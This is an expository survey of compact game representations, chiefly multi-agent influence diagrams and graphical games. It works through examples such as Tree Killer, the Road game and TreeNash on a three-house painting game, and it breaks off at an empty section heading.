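# Multi-agent influence diagrams compared with graphical games, action-graph games, game networks and networks of influence diagrams

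## Games, equilibria and the size of a game's description

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A game is a precise model of such a situation, for example an auction or a price war. The two standard formats for writing down a game, a table and a tree, grow so fast that a game with a few dozen players or moves will usually not fit in any computer's memory. From about 2000, computer scientists proposed more compact formats. One of the most influential is the multi-agent influence diagram (MAID), a network of variables in which every decision and every payoff belongs to an agent. The main alternatives are graphical games, which use a graph of players; action-graph games (AGGs), which use a graph of actions; game networks, which have separate links for probability and for utility; and networks of influence diagrams (NIDs), which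 are meant for agents who disagree about what game they are playing. All of these formats build on the same few ideas from game theory and probability.

### Players, strategies and equilibrium

A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff, or utility, is a number that measures how much the player likes the outcome. A standard example, which Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, use under its traditional name of Battle of the Sexes, has a wife and a husband choosing separately between two films, *Lethal Weapon* and *Wondrous Love*. Each would rather have company than not, but they differ over the film. The wife's payoff comes first in each cell:

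| | Husband: *Lethal Weapon* | Husband: *Wondrous Love* |
|---|---|---|
| Wife: *Lethal Weapon* | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Wife: *Wondrous Love* | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

A player who simply picks a film plays a pure strategy. A player can also randomise, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the player's actions. The expected payoff is then the average payoff, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

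uᵢ(s) = Σₐ uᵢ(a) × Πⱼ sⱼ(aⱼ)

The sum runs over every combination *a* of actions, and sⱼ(aⱼ) is the probability that player *j* takes its action in *a*. The probabilities multiply because the players randomise independently.

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against what the others are doing. In a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by changing only their own. Both spouses going to *Lethal Weapon* is an equilibrium because the wife's payoff would fall from 2 to 0 if she left, and the husband's from 1 to 0 if he did. Both going to *Wondrous Love* is another. In a third, mixed equilibrium, both spouses randomise. If the husband picks *Lethal Weapon* with probability p, the wife expects 2p from going there and 1 − p from going to *Wondrous Love*. She will randomise only if these are equal, so p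 = 1/3. By the same reasoning, she must pick *Lethal Weapon* with probability 2/3. They then meet with probability 4/9, and each expects a payoff of 2/3, which is worse for both than either pure equilibrium.

John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, possibly a mixed one. Kearns, Littman and Singh (2001) note in *Graphical Models for Game Theory* that Nash's paper contains a three-player game with rational payoffs whose only equilibrium has irrational probabilities, which no finite sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions can produce. Many algorithms therefore look for an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies.

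An ε-equilibrium can be far from any Nash equilibrium. Shoham and Leyton-Brown construct a game whose only Nash equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 500, but which also has an ε-equilibrium where each gets 1. At that ε-equilibrium, the first player could gain only ε/2 by switching, which is within the allowed ε. But if the first player did switch, the second player could then gain 499 by switching too.

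### Tables and trees

The table above is a game in normal form: it lists every player's payoff for every combination of strategies. With n players the number of entries is n times the product of the numbers of strategies. Ten players with three actions each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations and need 10 × 3¹⁰ = 590,490 payoff numbers. Each further player triples the number of combinations, and at twenty players the table holds about 70 billion numbers. Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Bhat, in *Action-Graph Games*, report finding an equilibrium of a game with 20 players and 13 actions each in 14.3 minutes, using a compact format. Its table would have needed 20 × 13²⁰, or roughly 4 × 10²³, numbers. (The paper prints a far larger figure, 9.4 × 10¹³⁴, which does not fit a game of those dimensions.)

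Unlike the normal form, the extensive form represents the order of moves and what players know when they move. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, illustrate the extensive form with a job market. A worker is hard-working with probability p and otherwise lazy. The worker knows their own temperament and decides whether to go to university. The firm's automated hiring system then receives information about the worker's education but not their temperament, and offers a job or declines. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

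The tree for this game starts with a chance node for temperament. Branches lead to the worker's decision nodes and then to the hiring system's, and each of the eight leaves lists a payoff for the worker and one for the firm. An information set groups decision nodes that a player cannot tell apart. The hiring system's nodes for a hard-working graduate and a lazy graduate are in the same information set, so the system has to treat the two graduates alike.

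A pure strategy in a tree specifies an action at each of the player's information sets. The worker and the hiring system each have two information sets with two actions at each, so each has four pure strategies. Converting the tree to a table gives its induced normal form, which has 16 cells and 32 payoffs, while the tree has 16 payoffs and one probability. The tree is therefore already a compact format compared with the table, and the gap widens quickly because a player with k information sets and m actions at each has mᵏ pure strategies.

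A game tree is still a wasteful description. Every additional yes-or-no move doubles the number of leaves, and La Mura (2000) objects in *Game Networks* that the tree lists a payoff at every leaf, even though many may be identical. In the job market example, the firm's payoffs depend only on whether it hires the worker and whether the worker is hard-working or lazy, not on education. Four numbers would therefore be enough, but the tree stores eight. La Mura adds that a small change in the rules usually requires rewriting the whole tree.

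Trees can also represent players who are unsure of one another's payoffs. This is a case of incomplete information, meaning uncertainty about the structure of the game itself. John Harsanyi proposed the Bayesian game in 1967 to model it, giving each player a private "type", such as the worker's temperament. *Representing and Reasoning with Large Games* (Jiang, 2011) notes that a Bayesian game can be encoded as a tree in which chance moves first and assigns the types. The encoding relies on a common prior, a single probability distribution over types that all the players accept. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) therefore seems too strict in holding that the extensive form covers only imperfect information, meaning uncertainty about what has happened so far.

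### Bayesian networks and influence diagrams

The compact formats for games borrow heavily from an older idea about probability. A Bayesian network is a graph whose nodes are random variables and whose arrows never form a cycle. The variables with arrows into a node are its parents, and each node comes with a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete assignment of values is the product of the matching table entries:

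Pr(v₁, …, vₙ) = Πᵢ Pr(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ)

A table that lists a probability for every combination of values of twenty yes-or-no variables has more than a million entries. A Bayesian network needs at most 80 numbers if no variable has more than two parents.

The job market gives a three-node example, temperament → education → offer, if both sides behave in a fixed way. Suppose that half of all workers are hard-working, that 80% of these and 20% of the lazy ones go to university, and that the system makes offers to 90% of graduates and 10% of everyone else. Hard workers then get an offer 74% of the time and lazy ones 26%, so temperament and offer are dependent. But both kinds of worker get an offer 90% of the time if they are graduates and 10% of the time if they are not, so temperament carries no further information about the offer once education is known.

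We can read this off the graph, without any numbers, using a test called d-separation. A path between two variables is blocked if it contains a chain (X → W → Z) or a fork (X ← W → Z) whose middle variable W is observed. A collider (X → W ← Z) blocks the path unless W, or something downstream of W, is observed. For example, if the firm hired by tossing a coin, temperament and offer would be independent, and both would be parents of the firm's payoff. Anyone who then learned that the firm had lost money could infer one from the other, because a hired worker must have been lazy and a rejected one hard-working.

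A set of variables d-separates two other sets if it blocks every path between them. *Identifying Independencies in Causal Graphs with Feedback* (2013) gives a theorem, going back to work by Verma, Pearl and Geiger around 1990, that d-separated sets are independent in every probability distribution that fits the graph. If the sets are not d-separated, they are dependent in at least one such distribution. An open path therefore means only that dependence is possible, since the numbers in a particular distribution may cancel out. MAIDs use the same kind of test to determine which decisions matter to which others.

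An influence diagram, which Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced in 1984, turns a Bayesian network into a model of one agent's choice. It adds decision nodes, whose parents are the variables the agent observes before choosing, and utility nodes, whose values add up to the agent's payoff. Decision nodes have no probability table. Instead, the agent chooses a decision rule, which gives a probability distribution over the options for each combination of values the agent may observe.

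If the firm is the only agent and the worker behaves as above, a graduate is hard-working with probability 0.8, so an offer is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2 to the firm and a rejection −0.8. For a non-graduate, an offer is worth −1 and a rejection −0.2. The best rule, hiring only graduates, yields 0.9 on average, compared with 0.5 for hiring everyone. But if the firm adopts that rule, both kinds of worker do better by going to university, and the figures of 80% and 20% no longer hold. A single-agent diagram cannot represent that reaction, because it treats the worker as a chance variable.

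### What a compact representation has to do

Here, the size of a representation is the number of payoffs and probabilities needed to specify a game. Jiang calls a representation compact when it is exponentially smaller than the induced normal form. Compactness alone is easy to achieve. A catalogue could assign each interesting game a short ID number, as Jiang and colleagues observe, but computing anything about a game would then require looking up its full table.

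A short description of a game helps with computation only if the running time depends on its size rather than on the size of the normal form. The usual test case is computing expected payoffs. In the normal form, the formula for an expected payoff has 59,049 terms for ten players with three actions each, and many equilibrium-finding algorithms evaluate it repeatedly. A format that yields expected payoffs quickly can speed up those algorithms exponentially without changing their output. Finding an equilibrium may still be hard for complexity-theoretic reasons.

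Compactness also has to be weighed against generality. A format is fully expressive if it can represent every finite game of the kind considered, compactly or not. Graphical games are fully expressive because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, one can always connect every player to every other and keep the original tables, although this saves no space. Congestion games are not fully expressive. In these games, each player chooses some resources, such as roads, and the cost of each resource depends on how many players use it. Every congestion game has a pure equilibrium, so the format cannot represent games without one, such as Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

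### Kinds of structure

A fully expressive format saves space only on games whose payoffs or information follow some pattern. The simplest pattern is strict independence, where one player's action never affects a particular other player's payoff. For example, a salesperson may compete only with colleagues in adjoining territories. If ten players have three actions each, and each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of two others, the description needs 10 × 3³ = 270 payoff numbers instead of 10 × 3¹⁰ = 590,490.

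Many games lack this structure. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, ice cream vendors on a beach affect each other only if they set up in the same spot or in neighbouring ones. Any two vendors who can choose the same stretch of beach might end up next to each other, so one cannot rule out an influence between them in advance, but most vendors have no effect on each other once they have chosen their spots. This is context-specific independence, where one player's influence on another depends on which actions are chosen.

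Anonymity means that a payoff depends on how many players took each action, not on which players took it. For example, a commuter's delay depends on the number of cars on the road, not on who is driving them. If the ten players are also interchangeable, the game can be stored as 165 numbers, one payoff for each combination of a player's three actions and the 55 ways the other nine players can divide among those actions.

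Payoffs are additive when they are sums of smaller pieces. For example, a firm that bargains separately with each of nine others earns the sum of its payoffs from nine two-player games. Describing the payoffs of ten such firms with three actions each takes 810 numbers, even though every firm affects every other.

Limiting what players observe shrinks their strategies as well as the description of the game. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, imagine landowners along a new road who decide in turn what to build, each seeing only the two plots just north of their own and some private facts about their own land. With three kinds of building, and not counting the private facts, an owner who sees two earlier choices has 9 cases to plan for, while one who saw nine would have 19,683. The MAID for this game grows in proportion to the number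 of owners, while the game tree grows exponentially. But Koller and Milch note that when different branches of a game involve different moves, a naive MAID can be exponentially larger than the tree.

Formats that exploit these patterns appeared within a few years of one another. La Mura presented game networks in 2000. In 2001, Koller and Milch introduced MAIDs, and Kearns and colleagues introduced graphical games. Navin Bhat and Kevin Leyton-Brown introduced action-graph games in 2004. The journal account of networks of influence diagrams was published in 2008.

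## Multi-agent influence diagrams: variables, information and strategic relevance

A MAID extends the single-agent influence diagram to several agents. Koller and Milch introduce it with a dispute between neighbours that they call Tree Killer. Alice is thinking of building a patio, which would be worth more to her with an ocean view, but a tree in Bob's yard blocks the view. She can poison the tree, which may make it sick. Bob cannot tell whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor, who makes it less likely to die over the winter. Alice must decide about the patio before winter, knowing whether a doctor has come but unable to observe the tree's health directly.

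### Variables and arrows

The MAID for this story has one node per variable, and its arrows never form a cycle. Nature determines the chance variables, TreeSick and TreeDead, which appear as ovals. Agents choose the decision variables, which appear as rectangles. PoisonTree and BuildPatio belong to Alice, and TreeDoctor belongs to Bob. Utility variables, shown as diamonds, hold the payoffs and have no outgoing arrows. Alice's payoff depends on whether she builds the patio and whether the tree dies. Bob has one utility variable for the tree and another for the doctor's fee, and his total payoff is their sum.

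Arrows have the same meaning as in a single-agent diagram, so the arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when choosing. TreeDoctor therefore has an arrow from TreeSick but none from PoisonTree. BuildPatio has arrows from both TreeDoctor and PoisonTree, since Alice remembers what she did. The arrows need not be causal, although Hammond and colleagues added a causal interpretation in 2023.

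If every chance and decision variable in Tree Killer is yes-or-no, the MAID needs 14 numbers: two for TreeSick, four for TreeDead, four for Alice's payoff and four for Bob's two utility variables. Koller and Milch's procedure for turning a MAID into a game tree leaves out TreeDead, because nobody observes it before acting, and averages the payoffs over it. The resulting tree still has 16 leaves and needs 34 numbers: 32 payoffs and two probabilities.

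### From decision rules to expected payoffs

Agents choose decision rules, as in a single-agent diagram. Bob's rule covers two cases, a sick tree and a healthy one, while Alice's rule for the patio covers four. An agent's strategy is a set of rules, one for each of the agent's decisions, and a strategy profile σ has a strategy for every agent.

A decision rule has the same form as a conditional probability table, so fixing the rule turns the decision into a chance variable. Once a profile fixes all the rules, the MAID is an ordinary Bayesian network. The expected payoff of agent *a* is then

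EUₐ(σ) = Σ_U Σ_pa U(pa) × P_σ(pa)

The first sum runs over the agent's utility variables, and the second over the combinations of values that the parents of U can take. P_σ is the probability in the Bayesian network that σ induces. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise their expected utility by changing only their own decision rules.

Suppose that in Tree Killer a poisoned tree gets sick with probability 0.8 and an unpoisoned one with probability 0.1. A sick tree dies with probability 0.9 if untreated and 0.3 if treated, and a healthy tree always survives. A living tree is worth 10 to Bob, and the doctor costs 2. The patio is worth 10 to Alice with a view and −2 without one. In one profile, Alice poisons the tree, Bob calls the doctor only if the tree is sick, and Alice builds only if the doctor comes. Alice then gets a patio with a view with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and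 a patio without one with probability 0.56, so her expected utility is 10 × 0.24 − 2 × 0.56 = 1.28. Bob keeps his tree with probability 0.76 and pays the doctor with probability 0.8, so his expected utility is 7.6 − 1.6 = 6.

### When one decision relies on another

To decide whether to poison the tree, Alice has to know what Bob will do if it gets sick. Bob does not need to know Alice's rules, because he can see whether the tree is sick, and the cause of the sickness does not affect the tree's chance of survival. With the numbers above, calling the doctor gives him 10 × 0.7 − 2 = 5 instead of 1 if the tree is sick, and 8 instead of 10 if it is healthy, so he should call the doctor only for a sick tree, whatever Alice does.

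Koller and Milch call this kind of dependence strategic relevance. A decision D strategically relies on another decision D′ if there are two strategy profiles that differ only at D′, and some rule for D is optimal under one but not under the other. A rule for D is optimal if no other rule for D gives the agent a higher expected payoff while the rules for all other decisions stay fixed.

Read literally, this definition is too broad. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) describes two taxis that stop in turn outside one of two neighbouring hotels, one expensive and one cheap. The second taxi sees where the first has stopped, so it should not need to know the first taxi's rule. But if the first taxi always stops at the cheap hotel, any response to its stopping at the expensive one is optimal, even a bad one, because the situation never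 arises. If the first taxi's rule changes so that it sometimes stops at the expensive hotel, a bad response loses money, so the definition would count the second decision as relying on the first.

The definition in Koller and Milch's 2003 journal article has an extra condition to deal with this. D relies on D′ only if one cannot make the old rule optimal again just by changing its responses to observations that had zero probability under the first profile. (Hammond and colleagues' restatement refers to the second profile instead, which would leave the condition without any effect.)

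### The s-reachability test

Checking the definition directly would mean comparing infinitely many strategy profiles. Koller and Milch replace it with a test that uses only the graph. An agent who has observed the values pa_D of D's parents does best by choosing the option d that maximises

Σ_U Σ_pa U(pa) × P_σ(pa | d, pa_D)

Here U ranges only over the agent's own utility variables downstream of D, since D cannot affect the others. The decision rule at D′ therefore matters only if it can change these conditional probabilities.

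To find out whether it can, one attaches an imaginary parent to D′, whose value selects the rule used at D′. D′ is s-reachable from D if, with D and its parents observed, there is an open path from the imaginary parent to a parent of one of those utility variables. "Open" has the same meaning as in d-separation, where observing a variable blocks a chain or a fork but opens a collider. The imaginary parent comes from earlier work on Bayesian networks by Geiger, Verma and Pearl.

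Tree Killer has three decisions and so six pairs to test:

| Decision to optimise | Other decision | Observed variables | Path from the imaginary parent | Relies on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeDoctor | PoisonTree | TreeSick, TreeDoctor | Blocked at TreeSick | No |
| TreeDoctor | BuildPatio | TreeSick, TreeDoctor | Leads only to Alice's payoff | No |
| BuildPatio | PoisonTree | PoisonTree, TreeDoctor, BuildPatio | Blocked at PoisonTree | No |
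| BuildPatio | TreeDoctor | PoisonTree, TreeDoctor, BuildPatio | → TreeDoctor ← TreeSick → TreeDead | Yes |
| PoisonTree | TreeDoctor | PoisonTree | → TreeDoctor → TreeDead | Yes |
| PoisonTree | BuildPatio | PoisonTree | → BuildPatio | Yes |

BuildPatio relies on TreeDoctor even though Alice sees whether the doctor came. TreeDoctor is a collider between the imaginary parent and TreeSick, so observing it opens the path. Alice therefore needs to know Bob's rule to interpret the visit. If Bob calls the doctor only for a sick tree, a visit means that the tree has a 30% chance of dying, and the patio is worth 10 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.7 = 1.6. If he called the doctor only to check on a healthy tree, a visit would mean that the tree was safe, and Alice should build only if no doctor came.

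The same thing happens in a card game that Koller and Milch describe, where one player sees a card and decides whether to bet, and the other sees only the bet. The second player must know the first player's betting rule to infer anything about the card from the bet. In the job market example, the hiring system needs to know which workers go to university, and workers need to know whom the system hires, so each decision relies on the other. But two agents who move simultaneously need not rely on each other. An agent can ignore the other's rule if its own payoff does not depend on the other's choice.

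The relevance graph has a node for each decision and an arrow from each decision to every decision it relies on. In Tree Killer, the arrows run from PoisonTree to TreeDoctor and BuildPatio, and from BuildPatio to TreeDoctor. Some papers, such as *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), draw the arrows the other way round. Finding every node that is s-reachable from one decision takes time linear in the number of nodes in the MAID, so building the whole relevance graph takes quadratic time.

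Koller and Milch prove that the test is sound and complete. Soundness means that if D′ is not s-reachable from D, then D does not rely on D′, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. Completeness means that if D′ is s-reachable from D, then D relies on D′ in at least one MAID with the same graph.

Despite completeness, D may not rely on D′ in the particular MAID being analysed. If Alice's patio were worth building even without a view, she would always build it, and Bob's rule would make no difference. The graph would be the same, so BuildPatio would still have its arrow to TreeDoctor. A test based only on the graph cannot avoid such superfluous arrows, which can make a game slower to solve but do not lead to wrong answers.

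### Solving a game piece by piece

The relevance graph shows which decisions one can settle before others. Koller and Milch use it in a divide-and-conquer algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium:

1. Find the strongly connected components of the relevance graph. These are the largest sets of decisions in which one can get from any decision to any other by following arrows. A decision that is not on a cycle forms a component by itself.
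2. Order the components so that none relies on an earlier one. Such an order always exists, because every cycle lies inside a single component.
3. Choose any strategy profile that gives every option a positive probability.
4. Take the last component and turn all the other decisions into chance variables, using their current rules. Convert the result into a game tree and find an equilibrium with a standard solver.
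5. Substitute the new rules into the MAID, move to the preceding component and repeat.

In Tree Killer, every component is a single decision. The algorithm starts with TreeDoctor and finds that Bob should call the doctor only for a sick tree. Given that rule, Alice should build only if the doctor comes, in which case building is worth 1.6 to her. Poisoning the tree raises the probability of a visit from 0.1 to 0.8 and her expected payoff from 0.16 to 1.28, so she poisons it. The profile evaluated earlier is therefore an equilibrium.

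This generalises backward induction, the usual method for games in which everyone sees all previous moves. It also works in many games where they do not, and it need not run backwards in time. For example, the algorithm solves Bob's decision before Alice's later decision about the patio. The starting rules must give every option a positive probability, so that each component's rules are tested against every observation that earlier moves might produce. They can otherwise be arbitrary, because a component never relies on the ones still to be solved.

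Koller and Milch compare this with La Mura's game networks, which also split games into components. La Mura's notion of strategic independence has no direction, so it cannot express that Alice relies on Bob but not the reverse. The division is therefore coarser, and backward induction cannot be used for dependent decisions.

The proof that the algorithm finds an equilibrium assumes perfect recall, meaning that agents never forget what they have done or observed. In a MAID, this requires an arrow into each decision from the same agent's earlier decisions and from the parents of those decisions. The assumption matters because the algorithm optimises one component at a time, and without it an agent with decisions in several components might gain by changing decisions in more than one component together.

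Suppose an agent chooses a red or blue button twice, earning 2 for red both times, 1 for blue both times and nothing for a mismatch. If the agent forgets the first choice, an agent who plans to press blue twice can't gain by changing either press alone, although red twice would earn more. An agent who remembers can first decide to match the second press to the first, and then choose red. With perfect recall, a later decision never relies on the same agent's earlier ones. Koller and Milch use this to prove that no agent can gain by deviating in several components at once. MAIDs can also represent forgetful agents, the subject of *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023), but this proof does not cover them.

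### The Road game

Koller and Milch tested the algorithm on their landowner game, in which a road is being built from north to south and the plots lie in pairs on opposite sides of it. Owners see only the two plots just north of theirs and some private information about their own land. They cannot see what their neighbour across the road will build. An owner's payoff depends on their own building, the private information, and the buildings to the north, to the south and across the road.

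With three kinds of building and three kinds of land, a MAID for 34 owners needs about 7,700 numbers. The game tree for n owners has 3²ⁿ leaves, or about 2.8 × 10³² for 34 owners.

Even four owners are too many for methods that use the normal form. The tree has only 6,561 leaves, but the two southern owners each have 27 possible observations and hence 3²⁷ pure strategies, while the two northern owners have 3³ each. Multiplying these gives 3⁶⁰, or about 4.2 × 10²⁸, pure strategy profiles. (The paper prints 4.7 × 10²⁷, which does not match its own formula.)

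In the relevance graph, each owner's decision relies on the decisions across the road and directly to the south. It does not rely on the decision to the north, because the owner can see that building and the northern neighbour's private information does not affect the owner's payoff. The components are therefore pairs of owners facing each other. The algorithm starts with the southernmost pair and works north, using the software package Gambit to solve a small game tree for each pair. It solved the game with 34 owners in about 1 hour and 21 minutes.

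The Road game is a favourable case because its components contain two decisions each, however long the road is. This also depends on limiting what the owners can see. *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Milch and Koller, 2008) considers a version in which owners see every building to the north. An owner in row k then has 3²ᵏ⁻¹ possible observations, which is more than a billion by the tenth row, and finding an equilibrium directly is infeasible in all but small games.

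Most of this information is unnecessary, but one cannot simply delete the arrows one at a time, because each owner wants to predict what the neighbour across the road will build, and that neighbour might be reacting to a building far to the north. Neither can safely ignore that building unless the other does too. Milch and Koller instead delete all the arrows into decisions, then keep restoring those that could help an agent, given the arrows already restored, until there are none left to add. In the Road game, each owner then observes only the two plots just to the north and their own private information, which brings the number of cases back to 27.

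Every equilibrium of the reduced game is also an equilibrium of the original, but the reduction can remove equilibria in which agents coordinate by reacting to something that does not affect their payoffs. Milch and Koller show that in some games, every agent would have preferred the lost equilibrium.

### What Koller and Milch left open

When all the decisions belong to one component, as in the job market example, the algorithm converts the whole MAID into a tree and saves nothing. Koller and Milch considered how to use structure inside components the most pressing algorithmic question. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (Blum, Shelton and Koller, 2011) later gave an exact method for this. One of its test games is a two-stage road game in which all the decisions belong to a single component. Owners first make plans, then get unreliable information about a neighbour's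 plan, and finally build.

Koller and Milch also left open how MAIDs relate to refinements of Nash equilibrium, which exclude equilibria that seem irrational. The taxi example has an equilibrium in which the first taxi avoids the expensive hotel because the second threatens to stop there regardless. But if the first taxi did stop there, the second would earn 3 at the cheap hotel and only 2 at the expensive one. Subgame perfection rules out such threats by requiring equilibrium play in every part of the game that can be solved independently. Hammond and colleagues identified these parts in MAIDs by extending the s-reachability test to chance and utility variables. They found that a MAID can have more of these parts than the corresponding game tree, so subgame perfection can rule out more equilibria in a MAID.

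Asymmetric games, in which the available decisions depend on earlier moves, are a more basic difficulty. Suppose the first move selects one of 20 people, who then makes a yes-or-no decision that affects everyone. The game tree has 40 leaves. A naive MAID has a decision variable for each of the 20 people, so each player's payoff table has to cover every combination of the first move and all 20 decisions. Each table has 20 × 2²⁰ entries, or about 21 million, although only one of the 20 decisions matters in any play of the game.

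Koller and Milch suggested representing context-specific independence explicitly to combine the advantages of game trees and MAIDs. One way is to store each variable's probabilities or payoffs as a small tree that branches only on the parents that matter in a given case. According to Hammond and colleagues, a MAID in this form never needs more space than the game tree.

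## Graphical games: which players affect which

A graphical game has one node per player, whereas a MAID has one for every variable. An edge joins two players if either one's action directly affects the other's payoff. Kearns and colleagues designed the format for large games in which everyone moves once, at the same time, and each player has few neighbours. For example, an employee's payoff might depend only on what they, their supervisor and their direct reports do.

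### The graph and the payoff tables

A graphical game consists of an undirected graph, whose vertices are the players, and a payoff table for each player. A player's neighbourhood contains the player and everyone who shares an edge with them. Each player's table lists their payoff for every combination of actions in their neighbourhood, and the actions of players outside the neighbourhood don't affect that payoff.

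If there are n players with m actions each, and nobody has more than I neighbours, the tables contain at most

n × m^(I+1)

numbers. A game with 100 players, two actions each and at most three neighbours per player needs up to 1,600 numbers, while its normal form needs about 1.3 × 10³².

Undirected edges make payoff tables larger than necessary when influence runs only one way. Suppose a fashion designer's choice between two styles affects 20 shops, each with two options of its own, but the shops do not affect the designer or one another. The designer has 20 neighbours, so the designer's table has 2²¹ entries (about 2.1 million), even though the designer's payoff depends only on the designer's own choice. Jiang uses a more general, directed version, in which an arrow from one player to another means that the first player's action affects the second player's payoff. The designer's table then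 has two entries and each shop's has four, so the whole game needs 82 numbers. In the size formula, I becomes the largest number of arrows into any player.

*Graphical Games* (Kearns, 2007) contrasts graphical games, which suit a small number of strong influences, with congestion games, which suit situations where many players each have a weak effect on everyone else. Players who are far apart in the graph can still affect each other indirectly, because one player's choice may change a neighbour's, which may change the next neighbour's. An equilibrium therefore has to hold across the whole graph.

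### TreeNash

Kearns and colleagues' algorithm TreeNash finds equilibria when the graph is a tree, a connected graph with no cycles. In the basic version each player has two actions, so the probability of playing the first action fully describes a mixed strategy. Below, v is player V's strategy, and likewise for the other players.

1. Choose any player as the root. "Downstream" means towards the root, so every other player V has exactly one downstream neighbour W, and possibly several upstream neighbours.
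2. Start with the leaves, the players who have no upstream neighbours. A leaf V passes W a table T(w, v), which has a 1 wherever v is a best response to w and a 0 everywhere else.
3. A player V with upstream neighbours U₁, …, Uₖ waits for their tables and then fills in T(w, v). The entry is 1 if there are strategies u₁, …, uₖ such that T(v, uᵢ) = 1 in every incoming table and v is a best response to u₁, …, uₖ and w. Such a set of strategies is called a witness, and V keeps a list of witnesses for each entry.
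4. The root does the same, but has no downstream neighbour to consider. This ends the downstream pass.
5. In the upstream pass, the root picks a strategy that has a witness, and passes each neighbour their strategy from that witness along with its own. Each player then looks up a witness for the strategies received and passes instructions further upstream, until the leaves have theirs.

An entry T(w, v) = 1 means that if W plays w, then V and everyone upstream of V have an equilibrium among themselves in which V plays v. The method works because the graph is a tree, so once v is fixed, the branches that meet at V no longer affect one another. The root always has at least one suitable strategy, since every finite game has an equilibrium.

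Suppose Uma, Victor and Wanda live in a row and each paint their house red or blue. Uma gets 1 if her house matches Victor's, and Wanda gets 1 if hers differs from Victor's. Victor gets 2 for matching Wanda plus 1 for differing from Uma. The graph is the path U – V – W, and the three tables have 4, 8 and 4 entries. Let u, v and w be the probabilities that Uma, Victor and Wanda paint red, with Wanda as the root.

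Uma is the only leaf. Her best response is red (u = 1) if v > 1/2, blue (u = 0) if v < 1/2, and any u if v = 1/2. Her table for Victor has 1s at exactly these combinations of u and v.

Victor expects 2w + (1 − u) from red and 2(1 − w) + u from blue. Red is better by 4w − 2u − 1, so he is willing to randomise only if w = (1 + 2u)/4. Combining this with Uma's table gives the 1s in his own table:

| Victor's strategy v | Witness u | Values of w with T(w, v) = 1 |
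|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1/4 |
| Between 0 and 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 only |
| 1/2 | 2w − 1/2 | 1/4 to 3/4 |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | 1 | 3/4 only |
| 1 | 1 | 3/4 to 1 |

If v were below 1/2, Wanda would paint her house red for certain, but by the table w would then have to be at most 1/4. If v were above 1/2, she would choose blue, but w would then have to be at least 3/4. So v must be 1/2, which makes her indifferent, and w can be anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4.

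In the upstream pass, Wanda might pick w = 0.6 and tell Victor to play 0.5. Victor looks up the witness, 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7, and tells Uma to play it. He then expects a payoff of 1.5 from either colour, and nobody can gain by switching. Wanda's choice does not affect Uma's payoff, but it determines which strategy Uma has to play.

The tables and witnesses represent every equilibrium of the game. The players could run the algorithm themselves, since they exchange tables and instructions only with their neighbours. But they would have to trust one another, because, as Kearns notes, players may have an incentive to deviate from such a procedure.

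### Rounding strategies to a grid

In general, the tables have infinitely many entries because strategies can take any value from 0 to 1. The practical version of TreeNash restricts strategies to multiples of a small step τ and replaces best responses with ε-best responses, whose payoffs are within ε of the best. Each table then has about 1/τ² entries. With a step of 0.25, three of the house-painting game's exact equilibria remain, at w = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

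To choose τ, one needs to know how much rounding can cost a player. Let k be the size of the player's neighbourhood, including the player, and suppose that no payoff exceeds 1 in absolute value. The expected payoff is a sum of 2ᵏ terms, each of which is a payoff multiplied by k probabilities. Kearns and colleagues show that if each strategy moves by at most τ, and τ is small enough, the product of the probabilities changes by at most 2k log(k) τ, with logarithms to base 2. The expected payoff therefore changes by at most

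2ᵏ × 2k log(k) τ = 2^(k+1) k log(k) τ

Rounding an exact equilibrium can lower a player's payoff by up to this amount and raise the payoff from the best alternative by up to the same amount, so the player can gain at most twice the bound by switching. If τ is small enough to keep this gain below ε, the tables contain an ε-equilibrium close to each exact equilibrium. They may also contain ε-equilibria that are not close to any exact one.

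The bound depends on the size of the neighbourhood and not on the total number of players, but it is very loose. For neighbourhoods of four and ε = 0.05, it requires a step of about 0.0001. Kearns later gave a much better bound, under which rounding with a step of τ lets a player gain at most τ times the neighbourhood size, so a step of 0.0125 is enough in the same example.

The slowest part of the algorithm is the search for witnesses, which tries every combination of grid values in a neighbourhood. For a neighbourhood of four, that is about 80⁴, or 41 million, combinations with the larger step and about 10¹⁶ with the smaller one. Adding a player elsewhere in the tree adds only one more search. For a given accuracy, the running time therefore grows exponentially with the size of the neighbourhoods but only linearly with the number of players. *FPTAS for Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria in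 Tree Graphical Games and Their Generalizations* (2016) presents an approximation algorithm that removes the exponential dependence on the number of neighbours.

### Exact equilibria on trees and paths

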